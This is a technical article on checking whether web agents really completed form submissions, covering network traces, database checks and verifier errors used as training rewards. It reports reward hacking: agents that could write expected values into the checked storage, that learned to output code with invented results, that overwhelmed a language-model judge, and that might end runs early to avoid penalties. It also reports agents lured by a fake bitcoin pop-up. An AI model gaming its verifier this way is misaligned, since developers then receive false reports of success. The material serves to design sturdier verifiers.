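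The length rule would be useless for background form submissions, because a JSON confirmation is usually much shorter than 930 characters. Comparing replies with a known failure should work better for these submissions. On a test site, a developer can submit the clinic's form without the phone number, save the reply, and check whether later replies resemble it.

### Redirects to a login page or homepage

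A verifier that accepts any POST followed by a redirect and a 200 will count a booking lost to an expired login as successful, unless it checks whether the redirects end at the login page. Some sites show the login form at the requested address, without a redirect. In that case, a password field in the response body is a useful clue that the login has expired.

A redirect to the homepage is harder to interpret:

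```
POST /appointments     303   Location: /
GET  /                 200
```

One clinic's site might redirect patients to the homepage after a successful booking, while another's does so when the session has expired. The homepage may contain a message that shows which happened. If it doesn't, the redirect and the homepage response are compatible with either outcome, and the verifier needs a later request for the patient's appointments.

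Treating every redirect to the homepage as a failure would be wrong for the first clinic, and this rule also misses many failures. Zhang's reviewed sample included 11 pages where the site had returned an error or a different page with a 200 status, and the rule caught only 4 of them. Where possible, the developer should make one valid and one invalid submission on each test site and record where each ends up.

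### Bookings reversed after the reply

A reply can be accurate when the server sends it and out of date a few minutes later. Suppose the clinic takes a deposit but confirms the appointment before the bank has approved the payment:

```
10:02:11  POST /api/appointments
          201  {"id": 4821, "status": "confirmed"}
10:02:15  (the recording ends)
10:07:40  (the bank declines the deposit, and the clinic cancels 4821)
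```

The trace contains strong evidence of success, but by 10:08 the patient has no appointment. A receptionist who reviews bookings by hand, or a queue that assigns each slot to only one of several patients, could cause the same reversal.

A server may also reply before it has finished a slow change. Shopify (2022) describes a request to remove products from a collection that can take a long time. The reply contains a job that the client has to check repeatedly, instead of the updated collection. Shopify's request to cancel a bulk operation likewise only starts the cancellation. If a user asked the agent to cancel an appointment on a site that works this way, a successful reply could arrive while the appointment was still in the calendar.

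Waiting before scoring removes some of these errors. Let `r` be the share of accepted bookings that the site later reverses, and `F(t)` the share of those reversals that happen within time `t`. If the verifier checks the outcome at time `t`, the share of accepted bookings that it wrongly counts as lasting is

`r × (1 − F(t))`

If a clinic reverses 4% of the bookings it accepts, and three quarters of those reversals happen within an hour, an immediate verdict is wrong for 4% of accepted bookings, while a verdict after an hour is wrong for 1%. The developer has to decide whether that improvement is worth delaying every result.

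To fix this failure, the verifier has to keep the browser open, return to the site later or use the clinic's own records, because reading the original trace more carefully won't help.

### An accepted request for the wrong appointment

The server can also accept a valid request for something the user didn't want, such as the appointment in June instead of May. Comparing the date in the payload with the task catches that mistake, but the comparison should cover every field. Suppose the clinic has two branches and the form selects the northern one by default:

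```
POST /api/appointments
     {"patient": "Ana Ruiz", "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00",
      "branch": "north"}
201  {"id": 4821, "status": "confirmed"}
```

If the user asked for the southern branch, a rule that checks only the patient, date and time would still pass a booking at another branch. It would also miss a hidden field such as `"repeat": "weekly"`, which could book a series of appointments. For each field, the developer should decide whether the value must match, may vary or must be absent. The trace contains enough information for these checks if the verifier can interpret any codes the site uses.

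### Sites that fake their replies

So far, the clinic's site has been honest even when its code was faulty. A hostile site can fake a complete set of evidence:

```
POST /api/appointments
     {"patient": "Ana Ruiz", "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00"}
201  {"id": 4821, "status": "confirmed"}
GET  /api/appointments/4821
200  {"id": 4821, "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00",
      "status": "confirmed"}
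```

There may be no clinic behind this address at all. Let `D` be whether a real appointment exists and `R` the replies in the trace. If the site sends the same replies in both cases, then

`Pr(D | R) = Pr(D)`

and the replies are worthless as evidence. The payload is less useful too. The trace accurately records what left the browser, but the site's own script put the request together and could send a convincing decoy.

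Agents can end up on the wrong site. The *WAREX* researchers added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to 112 tasks in REAL, a suite of copies of popular websites. GPT-4o clicked the pop-up's button in 109 tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. The button led to an unrelated prank site, where some agents tried to carry on with their task, including one that entered "laptop" in the search bar. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

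A verifier that matches only the path `/api/appointments` could accept a booking sent to an impostor site. Checking the full domain against the site named in the task prevents this. But if the intended site itself returns false information, no browser-side trace can correct for it. Opening the list of appointments doesn't help either, because the same site supplies the list. The verifier then needs a record that the site doesn't control, such as a bank statement or confirmation from the doctor.

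### Replies that never arrive

A connection can break after the server has stored the appointment but before its reply reaches the browser. If the agent tries again, the trace might look like this:

```
POST /api/appointments     (no response)
POST /api/appointments     409  {"error": "Ana Ruiz already has an
                                 appointment at this time"}
```

The 409 suggests that the first request worked, as long as Ana had no such appointment before the run, but a verifier that looks only for success codes counts the run as a failure. On a test site, the developer can rule out an earlier appointment by resetting the data. If the error were "This time is no longer available", however, another patient might have taken the slot.

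Centra's documentation lists status code 499 for cases where the client closes the connection before the server can respond, usually because the request took too long. The browser has already disconnected, so it cannot receive the code. Its trace contains a request without a response, which the verifier should treat as undecided.

*WAREX* offers a way to study such cases, because its faults can make the browser's record differ from the server's. Its software places a proxy between the browser and the website, with a separate encrypted connection to each. The proxy can decrypt a reply and replace it with an error page without altering the server. If it did this to a successful booking, recorders on its two sides would capture different traces:

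```
Browser to proxy      POST /appointments   500
Proxy to clinic       POST /appointments   303  Location: /appointments/4821
```

This example illustrates what the design allows, but the researchers didn't test it. *WAREX* chooses which replies to alter by their address and how often that address has come up, such as every third time. The paper doesn't mention request methods or report a fault aimed at a form submission. A rule for `/appointments` would presumably affect both GET and POST requests unless the developer added a condition.

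A proxy can also return an error without passing the request on. The clinic would then have no appointment, but the browser's trace would contain the same POST and the same 500. A verifier that sees only the browser's side of the exchange can't distinguish the two cases. Recording the traffic between the proxy and the server could distinguish them, and so could checking the clinic's appointments later.

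The same ambiguity affects real errors, because a gateway in front of the clinic's program may have generated them. For GraphQL, the response's declared format can help identify the source. According to the GraphQL Foundation's *Common HTTP Errors and How to Debug Them*, a gateway may describe an error in ordinary JSON but shouldn't label it `application/graphql-response+json`, so an error with that label probably came from the GraphQL service. An error in ordinary JSON could have come from either, so it is weak evidence about whether the booking reached the clinic's program.

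The faults in *WAREX* reduced agents' success. On WebArena, GPT-4o completed 12.4% of tasks through the proxy without faults and 5.3% with server errors. Telling the agent to refresh the page after temporary errors raised its success rate with server errors to 9.0%. These figures measure how well agents recover, but they don't show how often a trace disagreed with the server.

Refreshing is risky for an agent that submits forms, because it can repeat a POST. The 2026 version of *WAREX* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on runs that recovered from failures, which improved its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%. For form submissions, it would be better to teach the agent to open the list of appointments before it tries again, which avoids a double booking and adds the missing evidence to the trace.

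### Changes outside the recorded requests

Some successful bookings never appear as a POST. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. The trace contains one request to open it, and the booking then travels as a message:

```
GET  /graphql      101  (the connection becomes a WebSocket)
     sent:      {"id": "1", "type": "subscribe", "payload":
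                 {"query": "mutation { bookAppointment(...) { id } }"}}
     received:  {"id": "1", "type": "next", "payload":
                 {"data": {"bookAppointment": {"id": 4821}}}}
```

The GraphQL Foundation points out that GraphQL doesn't require HTTP, and the GraphQL server Hot Chocolate supports WebSockets, mainly for live updates. A verifier that searches only for a POST request will miss a form submitted over a WebSocket and fail the run. Chrome's debugging protocol can report WebSocket messages, so a recorder in the browser can capture them. The developer still has to write separate rules for these messages, because individual messages have no HTTP method or status code.

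A site can also store changes only in the browser. The *WAREX* paper mentions that REAL has a check that reads local storage, which is data a website keeps in the user's browser. If a practice clinic site saved bookings there, clicking "Book" might send no request. A network check would then fail every run, even those that booked the appointment, so the verifier has to read the browser's storage.

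In other cases, the recorder captures a message that the verifier cannot read. *SST-Guard* (2026) describes software that detects Google Analytics on websites that run it through their own servers. On one site, the requests were in base64, a reversible way of writing data as text. The software's network classifier missed the tracker, but its checks of cookies and the page's script variables found it. A developer who knows that the clinic uses base64 can have the verifier decode the message. If the clinic's script encrypts the payload before sending it, the verifier needs the key or an unencrypted copy.

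A proxy may be unable to read any of the traffic. *WAREX* lists certificate pinning as a possible obstacle. A program that pins certificates accepts only particular ones, so it rejects the proxy's. Recording inside the browser avoids this problem because the browser decrypts the messages anyway.

Finally, an agent with other tools can bypass the browser. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line for sending requests directly to three business platforms. Across four models, these agents completed 72.7% to 78.7% of 729 tasks, about as many as agents using a browser. They left no browser traffic, and the researchers scored them by checking the state of each platform afterwards. The researchers also tested command-line agents that could fall back on a browser. If such an agent booked the appointment from the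 command line and used the browser only to look up free times, the browser's trace would contain the search but not the booking.

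## Checking what the site has stored

Bechard and colleagues had access to the platforms where the changes took place, so they could score agents that left no browser traffic. The same approach helps when a trace exists but doesn't show the outcome, for example after a 504 or a missing reply. The verifier looks for the appointment itself instead of inferring from the response that the clinic stored it.

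How it can do so depends on the tester's access:

- If the tester runs the site, a program can read the site's data before and after the run.
- If the tester has only the patient's login, a second agent can open the site after the run and look for the appointment.
- If the trace also contains the appointment's number or address, a program can request that appointment directly.

### Reading the site's own data

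*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, describes the suite of 11 website copies that the *WAREX* researchers altered. The sites store their data in the browser. When the agent finishes, the test software compares the browser's local storage with what it held before the run. For a task that changes something, the task's author lists the values that should result, and the run passes only if all of them match exactly. On a copy of the clinic's site, the author might require a new appointment for Ana Ruiz on 14 May at 10:00.

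This check works without access to a server, but the agent can access the data that decides its score. REAL lets an agent run any JavaScript on the page, so a script could write the expected appointment into local storage without using the form. The agent can also open `/finish`, which displays every change so far. Garg and colleagues don't report an agent exploiting this, but training on the score would reward doing so.

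*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) uses six test sites, in English and four other languages, each with a database on the server. The test software resets and inspects the database through addresses that require a token. The agent doesn't have the token, so it can't do either. After a run, the software checks whether particular records exist, are absent or hold given values. If the task implies that nothing else should change, it also checks for unintended changes.

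That last check matters for forms because one submission can do more than the user asked. Suppose the clinic's database differs in three places after the run:

```
appointments   added     4821   Ana Ruiz   2027-05-14 10:00   confirmed
appointments   added     4822   Ana Ruiz   2027-05-21 10:00   confirmed
patients       changed   553    last_login
```

A check that looks only for the appointment on 14 May would pass this run, although the agent has also booked the following week. Let `Δ` be the set of all changes, `R` the changes that the task requires, and `A` the changes that do no harm, such as a new login time. The run should pass only if

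`R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ A`

The left half means that every required change happened, and the right half means that only required or harmless changes happened. The extra appointment violates the right half. The tester has to reset the database before each run and keep other agents out of it, or their bookings will appear in `Δ` too.

### GUI-Genesis: test sites that compute the reward

Building a site for every task used to be expensive. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 1,118 small websites for about $302 in total. Each site imitates one task from the mini-apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. A baseline agent first attempts the task in the real app. The coding model then uses the screenshots as a design guide and writes the pages, along with a server program that tracks the agent's progress. After each significant action, the program prints a line such as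 `RL_REWARD=0.6` to the server's own output, where the training software can read it. The coding model's prompt forbids displaying the reward on the page.

The server program has access to the cart's contents, so it doesn't have to interpret a picture, but it can still apply a bad rule. For the task "order a beef burger without onions", Cao and colleagues give an example formula that awards part of the score for a burger in the cart and the rest for the absence of onions. An empty cart has no onions either, so with equal weights the formula as printed would give half marks to an agent that did nothing. They do instruct the coding model not to reward merely opening the app.

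The coding model also tests each site by reviewing its own code and writing a script that performs the ideal sequence of actions. If the site fails, the model tries again, up to five attempts. This test can show that a correct run earns the reward, but not that an incorrect run goes unrewarded. After five attempts, 17.35% of the sites still failed. The researchers kept the last version of each of these sites so that the tasks would match those used for training on the real apps.

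On 149 test sites, the server programs gave the best agent full marks on 48.99% of tasks, while a visual AI judge passed it on 71.81%, a gap of 34 runs. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives by the judge, and they show a ride booking in which it failed to notice that the intermediate stops were wrong. The judge probably did cause much of the gap, but nobody labeled these runs by hand. If 17.35% of the test sites were also unverified, about 26 of them could have faulty rewards, which is a large number relative to the 34-run gap.

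The choice of reward made little difference to the trained agents' performance. On 149 tasks in the real apps, the agent trained with server rewards completed 63 and the one trained with the visual judge on the same kind of sites completed 62.

### Sending a second agent to look

On a site that the tester doesn't run, another agent can open "My appointments" to check what was stored. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits this work between two models. A general-purpose model turns the original task into a question about the app. If the task was to delete a file, for instance, the question is whether a search still finds it. An agent that specialises in operating apps then checks the app. It summarises both the original run and its own visit as short claims, and the general-purpose model decides whether they agree.

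The verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average across more than 3,000 recorded runs from three suites of phone tasks. The checks were also easier than the original tasks. The same agent completed 64% to 67% of the checks, in about six steps each, but only 28% to 54% of the original tasks, which took 12 to 15 steps. The verdicts were right much more often than the checks were completed, presumably because the original run often contains enough evidence by itself.

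In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the verifier first looks at the recording, starting with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't settle the outcome, it requests earlier screenshots. It operates the live system only after that, by clicking through it or running commands. In the paper's example, an agent has to buy a book, and the verifier only has to find the book on the order page.

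This verifier has a reported "success rate" of 83.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a suite of desktop tasks, against 55.9% for the acting agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's figure is the share of tasks it completed, according to the suite's test scripts. The verifier's figure is the share of the agent's runs on which it gave the same verdict as those scripts. A verifier that passed every run would have agreed with the scripts 55.9% of the time, so that is the baseline for the 83.1%.

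The scripts also made mistakes. The verifier agreed with human labels on 92.9% of runs, and the published rates imply that it passed about 12% of the runs that people had labeled failures. The most accurate judge that had only the recording passed about a quarter of them. This supports checking the live system, at least on desktop computers and with a strong model.

### Results on websites

The evidence from websites is weaker. It comes from the second of the two papers called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's system, a small model called the Judge turns the task into a list of checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any check is violated, the run fails. If some are unresolved and none is violated, a second model, the Probe, inspects the live site and reports back, at most twice.

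The researchers trained the Judge to choose useful checks and to stop when it had enough evidence. In their example, the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, so one slide without notes was enough to fail the run. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. During training, skipping the Probe increased both the Judge's reward for a correct verdict and its penalty for a wrong one.

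The table shows the share of runs on which each verifier agreed with the suite's evaluator. All the verifiers except GPT-5.4 used the same four-billion-parameter model for their verdicts.

| Verifier | Desktop (414 runs) | Phone (100 runs) | Web (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, which reads only the last screenshot | 63.71% | 68.25% | 57.75% |
| The verifier from Cui and colleagues | 65.34% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
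| GPT-5.4 as an untrained Judge, with the Probe | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% |
| Trained Judge, with the Probe | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |

The trained Judge was only five percentage points ahead of a judge that looked at one screenshot on the web tasks, and with 100 runs that difference could easily be chance. The desktop result for the verifier from Cui and colleagues is far below the 83.1% in their paper. The smaller model is probably the main reason, although the runs also differed.

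The web tasks came from WebArena-Verified, so the 62.75% partly measures agreement with checks of the network trace and the agent's closing report. A second agent that noticed a wrong date in the stored appointment would be marked wrong if the payload had the right date. In some of the disagreements, the second agent may therefore have been right about what the site had stored.

### When the checker changes the site

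A checker that can click can also change the records it is inspecting. Suppose the booking failed, and the checker finds an empty list of appointments with a "Book" button above it. It might misunderstand its role and book the appointment itself, then find the record the task required and pass the run. A less obvious case is a checker that opens "Reschedule" to see the appointment's time and accidentally moves it.

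Wang and colleagues instruct the Probe to inspect the site without completing or repairing the task. They still assume that probing alters the site, so during training they allow only one verification attempt per finished run. They also record the reference verdict before the Probe starts. Cui and colleagues have the verifier check the same run several times and take a majority vote, and they forbid it from changing the system during these checks. This let them use one copy of the system for every check, and repeated checks still improved accuracy.

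An instruction is weaker protection than a technical block. A tester could give the checker a login that can view appointments but not make them, or use a proxy to reject the checker's POST requests. On a site that uses GraphQL, the proxy would have to inspect each request, because blocking every POST would also stop the page from loading the appointments.

### Fetching the new appointment directly

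A verifier often doesn't need an agent to find the appointment, because the server's reply contains its number. Suppose the clinic answered the booking request with a 201 and `{"id": 4821, "status": "confirmed"}`. The verifier can then do the following:

1. Make sure that 4821 did not appear in the trace before the booking request.
2. Request `/api/appointments/4821` with the patient's login, and ask for a fresh copy instead of a cached one.
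3. Compare the patient, date, time, branch and status with the task.
4. Request the patient's full list of appointments and look for any that the user did not ask for.

Suppose step 2 returns this:

```
GET  /api/appointments/4821
200  {"id": 4821, "patient": "Ana Ruiz",
      "starts_at": "2027-05-15T08:00:00Z", "status": "confirmed"}
```

In Madrid, that is 10:00 on 15 May. The payload contained 14 May and the reply to the booking did not repeat the date, so a check of only the booking request and its reply would have passed the run. The follow-up request shows that the clinic stored the wrong day.

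Other replies call for different verdicts:

| Reply to the follow-up request | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 200, and every detail matches the task | Success, if the list contains no unwanted appointments |
| 200, but `"status": "cancelled"` | Failure, because the clinic has reversed the booking |
| 404 | Undecided at first, because some sites take a few seconds to make a new record available. Failure if it persists |
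| A redirect to the login page | Undecided until the verifier has logged in again |
| 200, but with the site's homepage | Undecided, because the reply contains no appointment |

If the site uses Post/Redirect/Get, the browser has already made a request similar to the verifier's by following the redirect to `/appointments/4821`. If the recorder saved that page, the verifier may only need to request the list of appointments. The verifier's separate request is most useful when a script submits the form and the page never loads the new record.

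A GET request should change nothing on a well-built site, so this method is less risky than sending an agent to click around. It also takes a fraction of a second and gives the same verdict as long as the record doesn't change. If the verifier saves the reply with the trace, a developer can re-score the run later without access to the site.

Fetching a record by the identifier in the server's reply fails when the reply contains no identifier or never arrives. The verifier can then compare the list of appointments with one it saved before the run. Checking stored records can't help when the test software blocks the final request, as ClawBench does, because there is no record to fetch. The accuracy figures for agents that check results don't apply to this method, because those agents search the site on their own instead of starting from the server's reply.

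### Errors in checks written as code

A program that reads the right record can still give the wrong result. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Grades the Graders?* at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They used coding models to generate 603 checks for office work, and every check gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 tasks, they then corrupted the most important number in the finished document, which would make the document useless.

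None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13, a check caught the error, but the software averaged that check with many others, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

These were documents rather than web forms, and a booking has far fewer values than a financial report. A check on a clinic booking can require every value to match, so that one wrong date fails the run. Shi and colleagues recommend such strict conditions for key facts. The episode shows why the self-test in GUI-Genesis is too weak, since it too confirms only that a correct run earns the reward.

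The same kind of corruption test is easy to run on a form. The developer starts with a database in which the booking is correct, changes one thing at a time, and confirms that each change makes the verdict a failure. The changes should include a different date, another branch, a cancelled status, a duplicate appointment and no appointment.

Code can also be too strict. In one task that Shi and colleagues examined, an agent that scheduled a meeting with a small difference in timing got zero, the same score as an agent that never tried. The test scripts in OSWorld-Verified seem to have a similar problem. Cui and colleagues' figures imply that the scripts passed 202 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs while people passed about 240, so the scripts must have rejected at least 30 runs that people accepted. A clinic check could make this mistake if it required the text "Ana Ruiz" and the site stored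 "Ruiz, Ana".

### Stored records compared with server responses

| Evidence | Access | Cost | What it covers | Main remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded response | The browser's traffic | Very low, and the site can be offline | The payload and the server's immediate answer | Misleading codes, later reversals, missing traffic |
| The site's own data | Control of the site | A quick query, plus building and resetting the site | Every stored change, including unwanted ones | Rules that are too loose or too strict |
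| A second agent's visit | The live site and the user's login | About 6 to 17 steps by an AI model | Whatever the site displays to that user | Misreadings, failed searches, accidental changes |
| Direct request for the record | The live site, the user's login and an identifier | One or two requests | The new record and the user's other records | Missing identifiers, expired logins, delayed records |

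On a test site, reading the database is the best way to find out what the site stored, provided the developer has also tested the check on wrong records. On a live site, a direct request uses fewer resources and is more predictable than a second agent. A second agent therefore makes sense only when the response contains no usable identifier and the site has no simple list to fetch.

The response is still worth recording when the database is available. If the database contains an appointment for 15 May, the wrong date, a state check fails the run whether the agent entered that date or the clinic's program changed it. The payload shows which of them caused the error. If the database contains no appointment, the server's reply may show that another patient took the slot a moment earlier.

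## Using network evidence as a training reward

A verifier's errors do more harm in training than in a test because each wrong verdict changes the agent, which then produces the next runs the verifier judges. An error that affects one run in fifty at the start can become common if the agent learns to produce such runs.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained small web agents on live websites with a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It works like this:

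1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The verifier gives each run a reward.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the run's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model so that actions from runs with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from runs with a negative advantage become less likely.

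The adjustment applies to every step of a run. If the agent picks 14 June instead of 14 May and the verifier passes the run, training reinforces the wrong click on the calendar along with the other steps. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 runs during training. If half of that many runs failed and the verifier passed 1% of the failures, the agent would receive about 270 rewards for failed runs.

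### What constant error rates do

Let `p` be the share of runs that truly succeed. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful runs that the verifier rewards, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed runs that it rewards. The expected reward is then

`E[r] = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p`

The first term, FPR, is the same for every run, so it cancels when the software subtracts the group's average reward. The remaining difference, TPR − FPR, is how much higher the expected reward is for a successful run than for a failed one.

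Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of this difference determines the direction of learning in a simplified model of GRPO. The agent improves if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They also show that the average gap in advantage between a success and a failure is

`(TPR − FPR) / σ`

where `σ` is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies these formulas to an agent that books the right appointment in 10% of its runs (`p` = 0.10), with a TPR of 0.90. The last column compares the gap in advantage with that of a perfect verifier. All the figures are illustrations, not measurements.

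| FPR | Rewarded runs that truly succeeded | TPR − FPR | Learning signal compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 18% | 0.45 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.85 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.89 | 89% |

Rosset and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about 0.45 for one older screenshot judge. At that rate, 82% of the rewards go to failed runs, but the agent can still learn because a successful run is twice as likely to earn a reward as a failed one. False positives affect a weak agent most because it fails so often. If the agent succeeded in half its runs, 67% of the rewards would go to true successes at the same false positive rate.

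False positives also cause the model to train on groups of runs that all failed. When an agent with a 10% success rate attempts a booking eight times, all eight runs fail in about 43% of cases. A perfect verifier gives them all 0, and Yang and colleagues' software discards groups with identical rewards. But false positives give some failed runs a higher reward than others, so the group is kept. This happens in about 99% of all-failure groups with an FPR of 0.45, and about 8% with an FPR of 0.01. If the errors are random, the resulting adjustments tend to cancel out over many groups.

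Experiments partly support this theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions during training, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although TPR − FPR was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Even slower learning produces a worse agent if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps.

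False positives can also harm training more than false negatives. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues with TPR − FPR fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. With correct rewards, it was 20.8.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward `r` with

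`(r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)`

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the correction changes a reward of 1 to about 1.12 and a reward of 0 to about −0.06. On average, a successful run then gets exactly 1 and a failed run exactly 0. The software has to apply the correction after comparing the runs in a group, because that comparison would otherwise cancel it. The correction also assumes that the error rates don't depend on the task or on what the agent did, which is doubtful for form submissions.

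### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Suppose a verifier checks the status code and the address of the booking request, but not the payload. Out of 100 early runs, 10 book the right appointment, 5 book the wrong one and 85 submit nothing. The verifier rewards all 10 correct bookings and 5 of the 90 failures, so its TPR is 100% and its FPR is only 5.6%.

Training then makes right and wrong bookings more likely at the same rate, because both earn the full reward. If their proportions hold, the agent eventually submits a form in every run and books the wrong appointment in a third of them. The FPR is then 100%, and the agent has nothing left to learn from because every run earns the same reward. The result could be worse if leaving the calendar on its default date leads to a submitted form more often than choosing a date does, since training would then favor the careless method.

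Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced similar effects with arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models with a verifier that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. In one experiment, it also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving.

In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept solving the problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already produced the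 rewarded pattern and whether that pattern correlated with correct answers.

They also found that a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer produced worse models than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at first. For a clinic form, a developer should therefore count the failures that pass the check and also look at which ones pass and how easily the agent could repeat them.

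Systematic false negatives usually only delay learning, but they can also teach odd habits. One model learned to answer in Chinese when its verifier rejected every answer in English. Similarly, a network check that uses only the last matching request could teach the agent not to open the list of appointments after booking, because opening it can make the check reject a successful booking.

These experiments used small models, simple problems and flaws designed by the researchers. Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies yet exist for the verification of agents, but agents have reportedly exploited verifiers during training. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the training reward rose higher than with their usual judge, but success on a separate test was much lower.

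*Gaia2* (2026), a test suite for agents that use apps, describes a case closer to form submissions. The agent had to make a single change, and a language model judged part of what it wrote. During training, the agent learned to fill its requests with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and earned false rewards. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the text. The same could happen with a clinic form that has a free-text "Notes" field if a language model compares the payload with the task, so a program should compare the name, date, time and branch instead.

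### What requiring two checks does

A developer could give a reward only when two checks pass, such as a screenshot judge and a network check. This lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers the true positive rate because a successful run has to pass both. If the checks make independent errors, the combined rates are

`TPR = TPR1 × TPR2` and `FPR = FPR1 × FPR2`

If they don't, the combined FPR is `FPR1` multiplied by the share of failures passing the first check that also pass the second. In this illustration, each check has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and the agent again succeeds in 10% of its runs:

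| Checks required | TPR | FPR | Rewarded runs that truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 97% |
| Two, with half of the false positives in common | 0.81 | 0.025 | 78% |
| Two, with all of the false positives in common | 0.81 | 0.05 | 64% |

If the two checks pass exactly the same failures, the extra check does more harm than good.

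A screenshot judge and a network check are unlikely to make independent errors. If a clinic's server returns a false confirmation for a rejected booking, the page's script displays that confirmation and the network check finds it in the response. If the developer forgot to require the southern branch, which the user wanted, both checks could pass a booking at the northern one.

Using several AI judges doesn't ensure independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine language models together provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the equivalent for a group of ten judges at 3.5. Both papers study models that judge text, so their figures don't apply directly to a screenshot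 judge paired with a network check.

A developer can measure how often two checks wrongly pass the same run by collecting runs on a test site that the database shows to be failures, then counting how many pass each check and how many pass both. A network check and a database check should share fewer errors than two readings of the same screenshots, although both could still contain the same mistake about what the user wanted.

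### A reward rule for the clinic

The following rule gives 1 for success, 0 for failure, or "undecided".

1. **Find the submission request.** Look for requests to the clinic's own domain with the expected method and address. On a GraphQL site, also check which operation the request names. If a complete recording contains no such request, give 0. If the recording may be incomplete, continue to step 4.
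2. **Compare the payload with the task.** Check the patient, date, time and branch, and make sure that the form doesn't ask for anything extra, such as a weekly appointment. If the payload uses codes, look up their meaning in earlier responses. If no request asks for the right appointment, give 0.
3. **Read the reply and follow every redirect.** Decide whether the server accepted the booking, refused it or left the outcome open. Look for positive evidence, such as a new appointment number with the status "confirmed". If the server refused one attempt, check for a later one.
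4. **Check the stored record where possible.** Read the database or request the appointment by its number, and look for appointments that the user didn't ask for.
5. **Decide.** Give 1 if the right appointment exists and there are no unwanted changes. Give 0 if the evidence agrees that the agent failed. If the reply and the record conflict, or the evidence is too weak, return "undecided".

Here is how the rule scores seven runs of the task "book 14 May at 10:00 for Ana Ruiz":

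| What happened | Payload | Reply | Stored appointment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent booked correctly | 14 May, 10:00 | 303, then a page for appointment 4821 | 14 May, 10:00 | 1 |
| The agent chose the wrong month | 14 June, 10:00 | 201, confirmed | 14 June, 10:00 | 0 |
| The agent left out the phone number, then corrected the form | 14 May, 10:00, in both attempts | 422, then 201 | 14 May, 10:00 | 1 |
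| The agent clicked "Book" twice and booked two appointments | 14 May, 10:00, sent twice | 201 both times | Two for 14 May, 10:00 | 0 |
| The gateway stopped waiting for the booking program | 14 May, 10:00 | 504 | 14 May, 10:00 | 1 |
| The site saved the wrong day | 14 May, 10:00 | 201, confirmed for 14 May | 15 May, 10:00 | Undecided |
| The agent never submitted the form | None | None | None | 0 |

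In the run where the site saved the wrong day, the user didn't get the right appointment, so a test should count it as a failure. But in training, a reward of 0 would discourage the agent's actions, which were all correct. Returning "undecided" keeps the run out of training and alerts the developer to a fault in the site.

If the verifier cannot read stored records, it can still score most of these runs from the trace. The run with the 504 would become undecided, and the one where the site saved the wrong day would wrongly get a 1.

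### What to do with undecided runs

The simplest approach is to leave out undecided runs and compare the remaining runs in the group. Counting undecided runs as 0 would punish some successes, and counting them as 1 would reward some failures.

But leaving out undecided runs gives the agent a way to avoid the penalty for failure. Suppose half the decided runs in a group succeed. A success then has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1, while an undecided run has no effect. An agent that often makes mistakes in the form could learn to end the run immediately after clicking "Book", before the server's reply arrives.

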